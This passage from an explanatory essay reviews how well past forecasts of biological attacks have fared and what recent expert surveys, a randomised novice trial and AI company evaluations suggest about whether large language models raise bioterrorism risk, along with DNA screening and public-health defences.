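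No such attack happened in those ten years or in the decade that followed. That alone does not prove the median forecast wrong, since an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times out of five. The survey also asked about nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks, for which the ten-year medians were 20, 15 and 40 per cent. If the four risks were independent, the chance that none of the attacks would happen was about one in three. Either the group was too pessimistic, therefore, or the world was moderately lucky. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for the forecasts of the 32 people who put the chance of a biological attack at 40 per cent or more.

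Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, judged the experts' predictive ability poor. They also noticed that answers clustered between 50 and 59 per cent, which suggests that many people had written 50. A forecaster may choose that number to mean "I don't know", but when the answers are averaged it counts as a prediction of an even chance. Lugar had chosen the experts himself and had said that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found that writers ignored this warning in most of the documents that cited the survey over the next two decades.

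In December 2008, a commission created by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent made a more prominent forecast. It said that unless governments acted decisively, terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and it thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) repeated the forecast in a report to President Barack Obama. According to the Arms Control Association, Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised it.

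The catastrophe the commission warned of did not happen, but the wording of its forecast makes it hard to score. The commission set no minimum number of casualties, so a defender could point to the ricin letters that two people posted to Obama in 2013, since some definitions would count ricin as a weapon of mass destruction in any quantity. The forecast also applied only if the world failed to act decisively, so the forecasters could say that their warning had worked. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected in 2010 to basing policy on worst-case scenarios, and events over the next few years supported that objection.

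Simulation exercises may have encouraged fears of a biological attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) summarised Milton Leitenberg's study of the assumptions behind them. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise, participants had to respond to a smallpox attack in which each patient infected ten others, about three times the historical average. Rehearsing an epidemic that spreads this fast may make people think an attack would be more dangerous, but the exercise provides no evidence about how likely one is.

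In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues used a Delphi survey to study how likely biological weapons were to threaten national security and how easily someone could misuse legitimate research. In a Delphi survey, experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This lets experts learn from one another, which Lugar's poll did not, but it can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer.

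In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020 (Ridley 2024). COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties, but the two men disagreed about whether human action had started the pandemic. In 2021 they were still discussing, in *Wagering on catastrophe*, whether it was time to name a winner.

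Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if Covid came from a laboratory, and later that a question on the forecasting site Metaculus would decide the bet. Ridley expected Rees to have to pay, but thought this would be the wrong result. In *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, Pinker wrote of winning but accepted that this would not resolve the scientific question. Even a win for Rees would not have confirmed a forecast of attack, because the dispute was over a possible laboratory accident.

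The forecasts that can be checked against events overestimated the danger. Their errors were not all independent, because Lugar's respondents and the commission made their forecasts within a decade of the 2001 attacks, when fear of terrorism was unusually strong. They also looked only five or ten years ahead, so their errors reveal little about the likelihood of an event that might happen once in several centuries.

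More recent forecasters have been less alarmed. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on particular risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biological threats less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall.

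### What experts expect from AI

Many recent forecasts concern large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because these models might give an untrained person advice that previously required an expert. In 2025 researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's answer was 0.3 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The full study is *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025).

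The 0.3 per cent estimate for human-caused epidemics covers accidents as well as attacks, so the chance of a deliberate epidemic must be lower. Accidents may account for much of the total. Manheim and Lewis classify an influenza strain that infected millions in 1977 and 1978 as an accidental release, though they are unsure what kind of programme it came from.

The researchers then asked how the risk would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The median expert thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had done it by April 2025.

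By the experts' reasoning, the risk should now be about five times their initial estimate. But later in 2025 the institute surveyed another group of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. Their question was slightly different, as it also counted outbreaks causing a trillion dollars of damage. The simplest explanation for the unchanged estimate is that a model passing a written test seems more alarming beforehand than it does after one has passed and no epidemic has followed.

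The estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high. Experience cannot show who is right, because even at 0.3 per cent a year such an outbreak would happen only about once in three centuries on average.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgement to model one part of the danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. In this model, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Those figures imply that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. The most important assumption is the ten-point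 rise in ability, which experiments can at least partly test.

### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that represent stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

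The trial's main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, compared with four of the 77 who also had AI, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices to finish.

The more detailed results are slightly more favourable to AI. People using it did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further before they failed, and had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would make AI a hindrance, to 2.62 times.

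The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it is unlikely to have missed one as large as they had planned for.

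For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked the 77 forecasters to predict the outcome before anyone knew it.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
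| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the work best, perhaps because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn. The groups were small, however, so the differences between them could be partly due to luck. Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, thirty kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

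The forecasters also estimated that their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made success five times as likely. They evidently thought laboratory skill was only one of several obstacles to an attack.

### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They expect people to get better at using AI, and note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer errors.

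Whether better models would help novices much depends on what held them back. In one of the core tasks the models often gave wrong answers, which better models should correct. But participants in both groups rated online videos more useful than any single AI model, and those who used AI most did no better than the rest in the task that the researchers examined. This suggests that the novices were held back partly by a lack of practical skill, the tacit knowledge that veterans of state programmes describe. Better models would help less with that, at least while novices still have to do the work by hand.

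The forecasters expected slow change. They thought that 7 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. The forecasts so far justify neither confidence nor alarm, because they have been wrong in both directions. These forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help in a real laboratory, while the experts surveyed earlier in 2025 had badly underestimated how soon it would match virologists on a written test. A new trial with current models would be more useful than another round of forecasts.

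Even a reliable result for novices would not cover trained scientists such as Bruce Ivins and Aum Shinrikyo's Endo Seiichi, the kind of people who have worried investigators most. Someone with training can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, which Hong and colleagues suggest may be why other studies have found AI useful to professional scientists. The trial also gave participants an equipped laboratory and all their materials and tested the tasks separately, whereas an attacker working alone would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project.

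AI companies run their own tests and set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards, but these thresholds can be hard to interpret. *AI and biological risk* reports criticism by the research group Epoch AI of a 2025 trial in which Anthropic measured how much its model Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon. Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of serious risk. People without the model scored 25 per cent, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125 per cent, which was impossible unless scores could exceed 100 per cent.

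*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a broader survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June of that year, did not ask separately about biological attacks. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and faults in essential infrastructure as likely causes, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

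### How far defences could offset the risk

One proposed defence is a law requiring companies that make DNA to order to check who their customers are and whether an order matches something dangerous. In the 2025 survey, experts' median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25 per cent when they supposed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent when they also supposed that major economies required screening and that the leading AI models stayed under their makers' control with safeguards against misuse. By these estimates, the measures together would remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk.

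This is the experts' opinion of policies that do not yet exist in that form. They judged the two measures together, so it is unclear how much screening would achieve alone. The AI safeguards also look difficult to put into practice, because several companies let anyone download their models and cannot enforce them on those copies. Screening has to be nearly universal, since a buyer refused by one supplier can try another in a country without the rule.

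Screening DNA orders will matter more if AI or other technology makes it practical for outsiders to build viruses, a danger that has not yet appeared in the record. It would not have stopped the Rajneeshees, Aum Shinrikyo or the sender of the anthrax letters, who all used existing strains of bacteria, or attacks with ricin, which comes from a common plant. Controlling culture collections and scrutinising laboratory staff are more relevant to attacks of that kind.

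Ordinary public health protects people whatever the source of an outbreak. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that bringing every country's human and animal health services up to a minimum international standard would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They assume these improvements would also cut deaths from biological attacks by a fifth. For an attack meant to cause extinction, they assume a reduction of only 1 per cent, because its designers would try to defeat vaccines and drugs. In 2014 only a third of countries reported that their health systems met the standards they had agreed to.
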